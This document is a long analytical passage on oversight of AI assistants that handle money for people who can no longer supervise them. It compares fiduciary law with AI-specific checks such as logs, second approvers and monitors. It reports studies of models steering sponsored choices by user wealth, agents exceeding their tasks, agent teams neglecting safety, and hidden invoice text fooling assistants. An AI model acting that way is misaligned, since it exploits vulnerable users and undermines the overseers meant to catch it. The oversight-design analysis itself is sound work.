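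A provider may run the same assistant for millions of people, so a fault in it can reach all of them on the same day, whereas Miss Buckley's niece could rob only her aunt. Suppose a provider has two million users, of whom 1% can no longer supervise the assistant. If a bad update causes it to renew a $15 monthly subscription that everyone had cancelled, the 20,000 users who can't supervise it lose a total of $300,000 a month.

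In this example, the 1,980,000 users who read their statements would probably protect those who can't. The provider would get complaints within days, and one correction would fix the fault for everyone. Someone who can't watch her assistant is therefore fairly safe from faults that she shares with people who can. Families have no equivalent protection, because one niece's honesty doesn't help another niece's aunt.

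A user who can't supervise her assistant is in much more danger from faults that mainly affect people like her than from faults that affect everyone. For example, an assistant might treat a request as approved after three unanswered messages. Most users answer, so they never see the fault. Those who don't answer include people in hospital, in prison or with advanced dementia, and hardly any of them will complain. A provider that looked only at complaints would conclude that the feature worked well.

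A company that adjusts its assistant to earn more without provoking complaints may, without intending to, end up earning the most from users who never complain. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but models do adapt to the user. Wu and colleagues found that, on average, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time, although the requests differed only in what they revealed about the user. The experiment didn't test how models treat a user who has stopped replying.

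When a company does find a widespread fault, it can act faster than any court. Ferreira distinguishes the principal's power to revoke an agent's authority from the operator's power to shut the agent down. Ruth can no longer revoke her agent's authority, but her provider can still shut it down. After the false tip and the other incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny. That was a reasonable precaution for tests, but a home assistant needs internet access for tasks such as paying the electricity bill.

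## Accounts of what the agent did, and who reads them

A provider can fix its assistant, and a court can order a relative to repay money, only after somebody finds out what happened. The usual way to find out is from an account, which is a report of money received, money spent and acts done. An agent with a duty to keep records must write down every transaction but needn't show the record to anyone. An agent with a duty to disclose on request must hand over the record when an entitled person asks for it. An agent with a duty to report at intervals must send in an account regularly, such as every year, even if nobody asks. Disclosure on request works only if someone asks, usually the principal.

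### The short list in section 114(h)

The 2006 American power of attorney act requires agents to keep a record of "all receipts, disbursements, and transactions" (section 114(b)(4)) and to disclose it on request, but it doesn't require regular reports. A power of attorney can remove the record-keeping duty, and a principal who signs a form that a relative printed out may not notice that it does.

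Section 114(h) lets the agent keep the record private unless a court orders disclosure or one of these asks for it:

- the principal
- a guardian, a conservator or another fiduciary acting for the principal
- a government agency with authority to protect the principal's welfare
- after the principal's death, her personal representative or successor in interest.

The agent then has 30 days to comply, and can take another 30 by explaining the delay in writing.

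Suppose Ruth's daughter holds a durable power of attorney. Ruth can't speak, so she can't ask for an account, and she has no guardian or conservator to ask for her. Adult Protective Services could ask, but it has no reason to unless somebody reports a suspicion. The neighbour can ask, but the daughter can refuse. She could manage the $180,000 for years and, without breaking any rule, never show anybody a figure.

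NCCUSL kept the list short to protect financial privacy. It reasoned that a principal with capacity should control who sees her finances, and that her fiduciary or personal representative can take over the monitoring when she loses capacity or dies. The privacy concern is sound, since many people have good reasons for not telling their children what they own. But an incapacitated principal's only fiduciary is often the agent, who would be monitoring herself. To offset the short list, NCCUSL allowed many more people to ask a court to review the agent's conduct, but a relative who has never seen the accounts has little to put in a petition.

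Utah's version of the Act, which FindLaw publishes as current in January 2025, closes much of this gap by also letting "an interested person" ask for the account "after the principal's incapacity". The principal keeps her privacy while she can still ask questions herself. In probate law, an interested person is generally an heir, child, spouse, creditor or someone else with a claim on the estate. This group includes people who want to know the balance for bad reasons, and it may leave out a friend like Shirley, who visited Miss Buckley every week. An agent who doesn't want to answer can also insist that the principal still has capacity.

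Even so, Utah's rule suits Ruth much better than the uniform one. It adds little work for an honest agent, who has to keep the record anyway. A principal who distrusts her heirs can probably exclude them in the document, since this rule is also a default.

### What conservators file, and whether anyone checks

The National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018) counts 39 states whose statutes require conservators to submit an account every year unless the court directs otherwise, and four that require one every two years. A 2017 model act also requires an inventory of the person's property within 60 days of the appointment. Without that inventory, someone reading a later account might not know that the person had owned a car, and so couldn't notice that it was missing.

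Under the *2005 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2005), a court order approving an interim account after notice and a hearing settled the conservator's liability for whatever the account had adequately disclosed. This protection is a fair return for disclosure if somebody has read the account, but otherwise the approval may protect an excessive fee that the account openly disclosed.

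Courts can check accounts in very different ways. The National Center calls it a review when the court establishes only whether the documents arrived on time, and an examination when someone looks quickly at whether they are complete and reasonable. In an audit, a trained accountant compares the figures with bank statements, invoices and other third-party documents. The National Center thinks that accounts nobody examines or audits do little except possibly deter theft.

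Many accounts seem to go unexamined. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in *Guardianships* (2004) that most states required periodic reports from guardians but didn't specify that courts should review them. Boyko (2018), in *Written Testimony to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging*, said that some courts didn't record whether accounts had arrived, and approved accounts without examining them. Her organisation estimates that state courts oversee at least $50 billion under conservatorship. *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019) reports that some New Mexico judges tracked overdue reports on index cards. The state's courts were also going through more than 24,000 closed cases to find out whether the people concerned were still alive.

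The most recent national survey, *Adult Guardianship Monitoring* (Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton, 2021), is a little more encouraging. It collected answers from 542 guardians, judges, court staff and others. Of these, 79% said their court required annual accounts. Only 5% said nobody was responsible for reviewing them, though another 16% didn't know who was. Just 11% thought their court had enough money for monitoring. Most answers came from a few states, and courts with better practices may have been more likely to take part.

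Missing accounts can conceal serious abuse. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, as summarised by NAELA, an association of elder-law attorneys. One of the guardians, a social worker in Kansas, filed none of the accounts the court required, according to Fox News' *Courts Failing to Detect Elder Abusers, Government Report Finds*. A court later convicted him and his wife of fraud and involuntary servitude. GAO chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common abuse is. In 2016 GAO still described the national extent of abuse as unknown, because courts lacked basic figures such as the number of guardians serving older adults.

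### What Minnesota's auditors found

Minnesota has the best evidence of what auditors find when they check conservators' accounts. It was the only state that made conservators enter every transaction in the court's own software, according to *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota* (Uekert, Pogach and colleagues, 2018). A central team audits the first annual account, every fourth one after that, and any that local courts refer to it. The state later added reviews to catch losses between audits, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *New Program Will Increase Audit Frequency for Conservator Managed Accounts*.

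Boyko, in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described the programme in 2016, when she was running it. Conservators had reported more than $908 million in assets the year before. An audit took eight hours on average, though a tidy account took one hour and a complicated one could take more than 40. The auditors graded each account, with these results for January to October 2016:

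| Level | What the auditor found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No problems | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as an expense in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several errors, such as missing income, but no concern about loss | 23% |
| 4 | Concern about loss, or loans, mixed funds or spending against the person's interests | 12% |

The money of one elderly man in a nursing home had apparently gone to nail salons and women's clothes. Another nursing-home resident, who had no driving licence, owned a new Ford pickup with expensive accessories. Some conservators had forged receipts, and the auditors also found an invoice for a prepaid burial account that didn't exist.

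The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's Conservator Auditing Program Earns National Award Recognition* gives an early figure of nearly 14% for the share of accounts at level 4, while Boyko's 2018 testimony gives 8.3% for a set of more than 1,300 audited accounts. Conservators may have become more careful, or the mix of accounts may have changed.

A level 4 grade is also only a suspicion, and reading the accounts achieves little unless someone acts on it. A Minnesota study in the National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation* followed 139 of these audits through the courts. In 31 cases there was a criminal charge, a finding of loss, an order to repay or a repayment. Some of the others had innocent explanations or bad paperwork. But in 22 cases the person under conservatorship died before the hearing or soon after it, and the court closed the case without finding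 a loss. In 11 more, nobody scheduled a hearing, though the person was alive. One conservator, a professional, was convicted of financial exploitation.

Minnesota does much less to check on guardians, who decide personal matters such as where someone lives. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) found that guardians in the cases it sampled often reported late and faced few consequences. The courts relied heavily on people outside the court system, including those under guardianship, to raise problems.

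### What an AI log can and can't show

Minnesota built its software partly to replace the shoebox of receipts. An AI assistant could also remove the need to type in records, because the system around it can log each message, sign-in and payment as it happens, at almost no cost.

The log will be far too long for most people to read. Suppose Ruth's assistant makes 400 transactions a year and the system records 25 steps for each. At ten seconds a step, reading all 10,000 would take nearly 28 hours, more than three times as long as an average Minnesota audit. Another AI model could summarise the log, but a model from the same provider may share the fault the reader is looking for, such as leaving out commissions.

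The provider also holds the log and decides how long to keep it, although the log may contain evidence against the provider. One remedy is to send a daily copy to storage that the provider can't alter. Another is to give every entry a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to recalculate all the later fingerprints, and a single later fingerprint kept elsewhere would expose the change. These methods can reveal later tampering, but not whether an entry was false when it was written.

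A log also cannot prove why the assistant did something. It might show that the neighbour's message arrived at 9.02 and that the assistant paid her at 9.03. The message may have caused the payment, or the assistant may have been following Ruth's standing instruction to repay the neighbour for shopping. An investigator could run the same model again without the message and see whether it still pays. The result would be useful evidence, but the model may not behave the same way twice, and the provider may have replaced it by then.

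Some facts never enter the log. It can show that the neighbour sent a grocery receipt, but not whether the groceries reached Ruth's kitchen. The forged receipts in Minnesota would look normal in it. Somebody still has to compare the log with the bank's records and occasionally check Ruth's fridge for the food.

### An account that someone could read

A readable account should fit on a page or two and give the act, the sum, the recipient, the instruction the assistant relied on and any departure from habit. Part of Ruth's might look like this:

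| Act | Sum | Recipient | Instruction relied on | Departure from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid electricity bill | $118 | Power company | Pay monthly, set by Ruth two years ago | None |
| Reordered blood-pressure drug | $22 | Pharmacy | Reorder when low | Hospital email says the drug was stopped |
| Renewed home insurance | $2,400 | Insurer | Renew every year | $1,250 last year; provider earns a commission |
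| Declined 8.30 scan | None | Hospital | No appointments before ten | First hospital appointment declined |
| Held request for money | $900 | Neighbour | None found | Usual repayment is about $60 |

The column for instructions is the most useful for a reader who knows Ruth. Her daughter would see at once that a rule about sleeping late made her mother miss a scan. The account should list requests the assistant refused or held as well as those it carried out, since a missed appointment never appears on a bank statement. It also needs opening and closing balances. If the opening balance plus income minus spending doesn't equal the closing balance at the bank, the account is incomplete.

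Departures from habit are hard to spot. Boyko's 2018 testimony describes ten warning signs, such as more than 12 vehicle expenses in a year, that had predicted 80% of Minnesota's level 4 audits. On 13 months of new data, the signs didn't clearly separate level 4 accounts from the rest. One difficulty was that conservators kept records differently, with one entering Social Security income every month and another once a year.

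An assistant has a better basis for comparison, because it can measure Ruth's spending against her own past. The Star Tribune reported that Minnesota auditors became suspicious when a brain-injured man's spending rose 58% in a year and included purchases at a beachwear shop. His daughter and conservator had to repay $24,746. The assistant should compare Ruth's spending with a period when she still checked her statements. If it compared each month only with the month before, the neighbour could go from $60 to $200 in small steps without any month looking unusual.

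### Who can get the log

Section 114 doesn't bind an AI assistant, so anyone who wants the log has to ask the provider. Most American states have adopted some form of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015, a model law on access to online accounts. The act lets a person's agent under a power of attorney get the content of her electronic communications only if the power expressly grants authority over it. General authority is normally enough for her other digital records, including a catalogue showing who wrote to whom and when. A conservator needs a court order even for the catalogue.

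If the provider offers a setting for naming who may see the account, and the user can change it at any time, the user's choice there overrides her power of attorney. The power of attorney overrides the provider's standard terms. The provider may charge a reasonable fee for access and needn't hand over anything the user has deleted. A fiduciary may not use this access to impersonate the user, so Ruth's daughter should apply for the records rather than sign in as her mother.

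The drafters were thinking of things like email and photographs, and it is unclear how the law applies to conversations with an assistant. If Ruth's messages to the assistant count as communications, a daughter whose document lacks the express clause could get a list of payments but not the instructions behind them. If they are ordinary records, the daughter's general authority may be enough to get the instructions too. Either way, she may be unable to get the provider's internal data on how it ranks insurers, because the law covers only records in which the user has a right or interest.

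If Ruth signed no power of attorney and chose no setting for sharing the agent's records, her relatives would probably have to go to court to see any record of what it did. A provider could prevent most such cases by asking each user during set-up who should receive the agent's regular reports if she stops reading them. That person could see the sums paid and who received them without reading her letters.

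### Why a random check misses the worst theft

Suppose the person who receives Ruth's account has time to check 40 of the year's 400 transactions, and picks them at random. Eight of the 400 are improper, each a $60 repayment for groceries that never arrived. The check misses all eight only if every one of them falls among the 360 transactions that nobody looks at:

(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (353/393) ≈ 0.43

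The chance of finding at least one false repayment is therefore about 57%, which is respectable for a tenth of the work. If the neighbour does the same for three years, the chance rises to about 92%.

Now suppose the only improper transaction is a $20,000 transfer. The chance that it is among the 40 is 40/400, or 10%. Raising that to 90% would take 360 checks, compared with about 100 for the groceries. The transfer is worth about 42 times as much as the eight repayments together, but a random check is much less likely to find it. It also happens only once, so next year's check won't find it.

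The reader can do better with the same 40 checks. If 12 of the year's transactions are for more than $1,000 or go to someone new, she can check all 12, then pick 28 at random from the other 388. She is then certain to look at the $20,000 transfer, though a good forgery might still fool her. Her chance of finding at least one of the eight grocery payments falls from 57% to about 45%, which is a small loss.

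A thief who knows about the $1,000 limit might take the $20,000 in 25 payments of $800. Applying the limit to each recipient's monthly total would catch many such schemes. Even if all 25 payments stayed under that limit, the 28 random checks would find at least one about 86% of the time, because splitting the money creates more fraudulent transactions to find. Random checks are good at catching repeated small thefts, but someone needs to review every large payment.

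The same goes for unusual acts that cost nothing. Neither declining the scan nor changing the bank details for Ruth's care home would exceed a spending limit, but the changed details could send the next payment to a fraudster. Someone should check acts like these every time, preferably before the next payment goes out.

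## Requiring a second agent

Somebody can check a large payment before it goes out only if the payment has to wait for that person's agreement. A principal can arrange this by naming a co-agent, a second agent with authority over the same matters, and requiring the two to agree. But co-agents don't always have to agree, and the protection they give depends on how they may act:

| How co-agents act | If one is dishonest | If one doesn't answer |
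|---|---|---|
| Independently | Can empty the account alone | The others carry on |
| By majority, with three agents | Needs one other agent to help or not notice | The other two can act if they agree |
| Only together | Needs every other agent to help or not notice | Nothing happens |

Adding a second agent who can act alone increases the risk of theft. If 3% of agents steal, the risk is 3% with one agent and nearly 6% with two.

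### Section 111

Under section 111(a) of the 2006 American power of attorney act, each co-agent may nevertheless act alone unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. NCCUSL wanted this rule to discourage principals from signing separate, equally broad powers for different people, and to help agents deal with outsiders who were reluctant to accept one agent's word when the document named two.

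NCCUSL didn't mean to encourage the use of co-agents, though. A principal who is well has to monitor two people instead of one, and they may do inconsistent things with her property. Once she loses capacity, they are more likely to "vie for control of the principal and the principal's property". Requiring a majority or unanimity makes the power harder to use, especially if the agents live far apart or disagree. NCCUSL advised naming one agent and one or more successors, who take over if that agent dies, resigns or can't serve. A successor can keep paying her bills, but no second person has to approve what the serving agent does.

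Co-agents have no general duty to watch each other. Under section 111(c), an agent who neither takes part in another agent's breach of duty nor conceals it isn't liable for it. Under section 111(d), however, an agent who has actual knowledge of a breach or imminent breach must notify the principal and, if she is incapacitated, take whatever action is reasonably appropriate to protect her. An agent who fails to do so is liable for the foreseeable losses that doing so could have prevented.

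The weakness of this rule is that an agent who never opens the bank statements never acquires actual knowledge, and even a suspicious agent may not have it. In the English case *The Public Guardian v SR & Anor*, a mother had appointed SR and NC as agents who could each act alone. SR put the mother's house on the market, and NC began to suspect that SR was mismanaging the mother's money. Under the American rule, NC's suspicion alone might not have created a duty to act. But because a co-agent is also one of the principal's fiduciaries, they can at least ask to see the records.

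### Joint agents in England

English law has the opposite default. Under section 10 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, agents must act "jointly", meaning only together, unless the principal specifies otherwise. She can let them act "jointly and severally", meaning together or alone, or require joint action only for some matters.

A principal can't have her agents decide by majority. In *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* (2023), the court held that the statute's list of options is complete, and majority rule isn't on it. According to the law reporters at ICLR, the judge accepted that ruling out majority decisions could be cumbersome. A principal who appoints agents jointly and severally also can't give one of them the final word in a disagreement.

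Joint agents count as a single unit, so if one dies or drops out, the others also lose their authority unless the document provides for this. 39 Essex Chambers' *Miles & Beattie v The Public Guardian* describes principals who wanted the surviving agent to carry on alone. A judge struck out those provisions, and the principals appealed. Since that appeal, a principal has been able to provide in advance for a surviving agent to continue, as the law firm Wrigleys explains in *Helpful case gives LPA donors more choice and control* (2016). The default is better under Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, which lets the remaining agents continue unless the document expressly provides otherwise. A principal who requires two signatures should name a replacement for each signer, because otherwise she may be left with no agent.

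### What a second signature is worth

An AI assistant can't be a co-agent under either law. The American act requires a person, and the English one requires an adult or, for property, a trust corporation. A provider could build software that holds a payment until a human agent or a second AI approves it.

Suppose each of two agents wrongly approves 5% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, both approve a bad request in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If their errors are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is

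p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each agent's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and 1 means that they always make mistakes together. With a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031, or 3.1%.

Out of 10,000 bad requests, one agent would approve 500, an independent pair would approve 25, and the correlated pair would approve 310. An independent second agent would stop 95% of the first agent's mistakes, but a correlated one would stop only 38%.

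A correlation of 0.6 between two AI models' errors is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, and the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was a Claude model and a Gemini model. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

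| Pair of agents | Correlation | Both approve a bad request, if each errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Leading model and small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Always wrong together | 1 | 5% |

The second row is less attractive than it looks because the small models in that test were right only about two-thirds of the time. They would approve far more than 5% of bad requests and hold up many good ones. None of these tests involved approving payments, so the correlations for an assistant like Ruth's could be higher or lower.

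Better models don't remove the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Better models still help. Two agents that each err 2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, would both approve only 1.1% of bad requests, better than the average pair in the table. But most of that improvement comes from the models' accuracy rather than from adding a second agent.

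### Two copies of one model

Two copies of the same model are an especially weak pair because they share training and so tend to make the same mistakes. If hidden text in a roofer's invoice fools the first copy, it will probably fool the second. They also have the same provider, which may have set both to favour the same insurer.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge whether answers were correct. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the model's own as when it was another model's. This happened even though each model judged in a fresh session and wasn't told which model had written the answer.

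Using a different model for the second agent can help catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the outside model's ability may have mattered more than the fact that it was a different model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The study was small, and some of its records were incomplete.

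Using a different model for the second agent also doesn't help if both agents rely on the same false evidence. If a fraudster emails new bank details for the hospital, two agents running on different companies' models could both rely on the email and approve the payment. The second agent should get its evidence elsewhere, for example by phoning the hospital on a number that Ruth used before the email arrived.

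### When each agent leaves the checking to the other

A second agent can also make the first one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

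In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaves alone, or in one team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

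Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis software less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and in their analysis these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fit the news task less well.

Review was the arrangement most like a second signature, because a coding agent couldn't finish its part until a reviewer approved it. Review didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coding agent personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

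In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one coding agent became the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any part of it. In a separate test on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams divided up a large job. Two agents who both see the whole payment request may leave less to each other. Still, if Ruth's daughter and the assistant both have to approve a payment to the roofer, each could take the other's approval as proof that somebody checked. It would be better to write down who checks what. The assistant could compare the price and account number with earlier records, and the daughter could find out whether Ruth hired him. The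 daughter should also be responsible for the payment as a whole.

### The human who approves without reading

The second signature could come from a person, who would know things that a model doesn't and be less likely to share its blind spots. But people often approve requests without reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who were using a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

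In the published counts, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The main problem was that the testers missed nearly everything, rather than that they tended to miss the same commands as the check. The correlation between the two sets of errors works out at only about 0.09. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

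Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. About a third let the assistant read recent bank transactions or buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. People who could set rules in advance did worse, because they mostly chose "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made everyone more relaxed.

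Asking for approval less often should help. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of its agent's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, but people seem to pay more attention to a whole plan. If Ruth's daughter had to approve all 400 of the year's transactions, she would probably stop reading the requests by spring, but she might read them all if there were only 12.

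### Which acts need two signatures

A second signature is worth the wait when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when the second signer can get information that the first doesn't have. For routine payments, it mostly causes delay. If each agent wrongly refuses 5% of good payments and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve would hold up 39 of 400 good payments a year, compared with 20 for one agent.

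| Act | If it is a mistake | If it waits a week | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the $118 electricity bill | The company can refund it | Possible late fee | One |
| Repay the neighbour's usual $60 | Small loss | The neighbour is out of pocket | One |
| Pay the roofer's $6,000 deposit | Ruth may never get it back | A leak may get worse | Two |
| Change the care home's bank details | A fraudster may get the next $10,000 | The home waits for its money | Two |
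| Sell the house | Very hard to reverse | Little harm in most sales | Two |

Gifts, changes to who inherits an account, and changes to the list of signers should also need two signatures. A payment that benefits one of the signers needs approval from somebody who gains nothing from it. Either signer alone should be able to pause a doubtful payment, but not to cancel Ruth's electricity or insurance.

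Ruth's case is difficult because she has few people to choose from. If her power of attorney names only her daughter, nobody can add a co-agent unless Ruth recovers enough to sign a new document. The obvious second signer is the neighbour, whose payments the daughter wants to stop. If both had to sign, either could hold up Ruth's care to win the argument. It might be safer to have somebody who could inspect the daughter's decisions without having to approve them.

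## Monitors, courts and public offices that object in the principal's place

A monitor inspects what an agent does but takes no part in the decisions. Before her stroke, Ruth could do far more than inspect. She could look at a payment, complain about it, hold it up while she asked questions, and get rid of the agent if she disliked the answers. After the stroke these jobs may fall to different people, so it helps to treat them as four separate powers:

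- to be informed, by seeing the records or getting an alert
- to complain to someone who has to consider the complaint, such as a court
- to suspend the agent, or one of its acts, for a limited time
- to dismiss the agent for good.

These powers call for different amounts of evidence. Suppose an agent is about to send $20,000 to a clinic that may not exist. If the clinic is genuine, holding the payment for a week costs Ruth $500 in stopgap care. If p is the chance of fraud, the hold is worthwhile when

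p × $20,000 > (1 − p) × $500

which is true whenever p is above about 2.4%. Dismissing an honest agent might cost her $10,000 in legal fees and unpaid bills. If dismissal would save the same $20,000, it makes sense only when p is above 33%. Somebody who sees a one-in-ten chance of fraud should therefore stop the payment and leave the agent in place.

| Who | Be informed | Complain | Suspend | Dismiss |
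|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in New York | On request | To a court | Through a court | Through a court |
| Monitor in British Columbia | On request, and may visit | To a public office | In effect, by resigning | No |
| Broker's trusted contact | If the broker calls | To the broker | No | No |
| Broker or investment adviser | Sees the account | To regulators | One payment, for weeks | No |
| Relative or carer under the 2006 American act | No right to the records | To a court | Through a court | Through a court |
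| Public Guardian in England and Wales | By investigating | To a court | Through a court | Through a court |
| Supervisor in Germany | Yes | To a court | Through a court | With a court's approval |
| Supervisor in Japan | Yes | To a court | Through a court | Through a court |

Almost everyone in the table needs a court to stop an agent, even for a day.

### Monitors whom the principal names

New York lets a principal name a monitor in the power of attorney. Under the statute, the monitor can make the agent produce a record of every receipt, payment and transaction, and can also get such records from third parties (New York State Senate, *Appointment of monitor*, 2014). The agent has 15 days to answer a written request, according to FindLaw. If no record arrives, the monitor can ask a court to compel the agent to produce it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1510* also lists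 monitors among the people who can ask a court to remove an agent who has broken a duty or is unfit.

The right to request records from third parties is probably the most useful one, because an agent can forge a receipt more easily than the bank's own copy of a statement. But New York imposes no fiduciary duty on the monitor, so Ruth probably couldn't sue a friend who accepted the job and never asked for a statement.

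British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996) is stricter. It covers agreements in which an adult names a representative to help her make decisions or to make them for her. If the representative will handle routine finances, such as bills and pension payments, the agreement must normally name a monitor, or the financial part is invalid. The adult doesn't need a monitor if her representative is her spouse, a trust company, a credit union or the Public Guardian and Trustee (a provincial office), or if she names two or more representatives who must always agree.

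A Canadian monitor must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the representative is behaving properly. The monitor may visit the adult and talk to her, and nobody looking after her may prevent this. A monitor who suspects a breach must tell the adult and every representative why, and can demand a report. If the answers don't resolve the suspicion, the monitor must promptly inform the Public Guardian and Trustee.

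Miss Buckley's friend Shirley could have been a good monitor. If she had been able to compare the bank statements with what she saw on her weekly visits, she might have raised the alarm months before the building society did. That is only one case, though, and nobody knows how many thefts monitors prevent.

Under the Canadian act, a required monitor can suspend the representative's authority by resigning, though the drafters may not have thought of this as a power. The suspension lasts until the Public Guardian and Trustee or a court appoints a replacement, or the court decides that none is necessary. A resignation takes effect as soon as everyone entitled to written notice has it, and the monitor needn't give a reason. A worried monitor can therefore stop an agent quickly, but so can a lazy or spiteful one, and the adult's bills then go unpaid while somebody looks for a replacement.

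Some principals won't want a friend reading their bank statements. New York lets them choose whether to appoint a monitor, and a monitor in British Columbia may disclose what she learns only to do her job, assist an official investigation or deal with a court. A monitor who sides with the agent is a worse problem, and quite likely if the agent suggested her. She is still less dangerous than a dishonest co-agent, because she can't move money. Ruth would be about as well protected as she was with no monitor, unless other people stopped watching because they thought the monitor was.

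Good monitors may also be hard to find. In British Columbia, a monitor named in the agreement is reimbursed for expenses but receives a fee only if the agreement sets one and a court approves it. The Public Guardian and Trustee can authorise pay from the adult's assets for a monitor it appoints. If a professional spent two hours a month on Ruth's account at $60 an hour, the cost would be $1,440 a year, or 0.8% of her $180,000 in savings. That seems reasonable for her, but not for someone with $5,000.

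### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact knows much less than a monitor. Rininger (2023) describes rules from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, under which firms invite customers to name someone the firm can call if it suspects financial abuse. The contact gets no authority over the account. A typical call might only warn that the customer may be the target of a scam and suggest that the contact talk to her. This protects her privacy well, but the contact hears nothing until the firm becomes suspicious, and can't check whether it should have been suspicious sooner.

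Even so, a phone call often seems to be enough. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin, Umar and Yi that reaching a trusted contact resolves nine cases in ten. The firm doesn't have to call a contact it suspects, who in Ruth's case could be her daughter or her neighbour.

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, trained staff review the case. They can then send the contact a short message that gives the general reason and encourages a check-in but includes none of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

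OpenAI's feature does not cover money, dementia or a user who has stopped replying, and the named contact can't pause anything. Google's Inactive Account Manager does act when a user goes inactive, but only after at least three months. OpenAI already has most of what a financial version would need, including a contact who has agreed to serve and employees who review an alarm before anyone acts on it. Detecting when to raise the alarm would be harder, because trying to detect a decline in judgment produces many false alarms.

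### Outsiders who can hold a payment

Banks and brokers see money leave an account, so they don't need to wait for a relative to notice. For a long time, American brokers could do little about it. They had to report suspicious payments to the Treasury, but the money was often gone before anyone investigated, and privacy law made it hard to phone the family.

In 2016 an association of state securities regulators approved a model law that lets brokers and investment advisers call a trusted contact and delay a suspicious payment from an older customer's account. The delay can last 15 to 25 days, and a regulator or adult protective services can add another 10. The firm must investigate and send them the results. The law doesn't require anyone to use these powers, reward those who do, or penalize those who don't.

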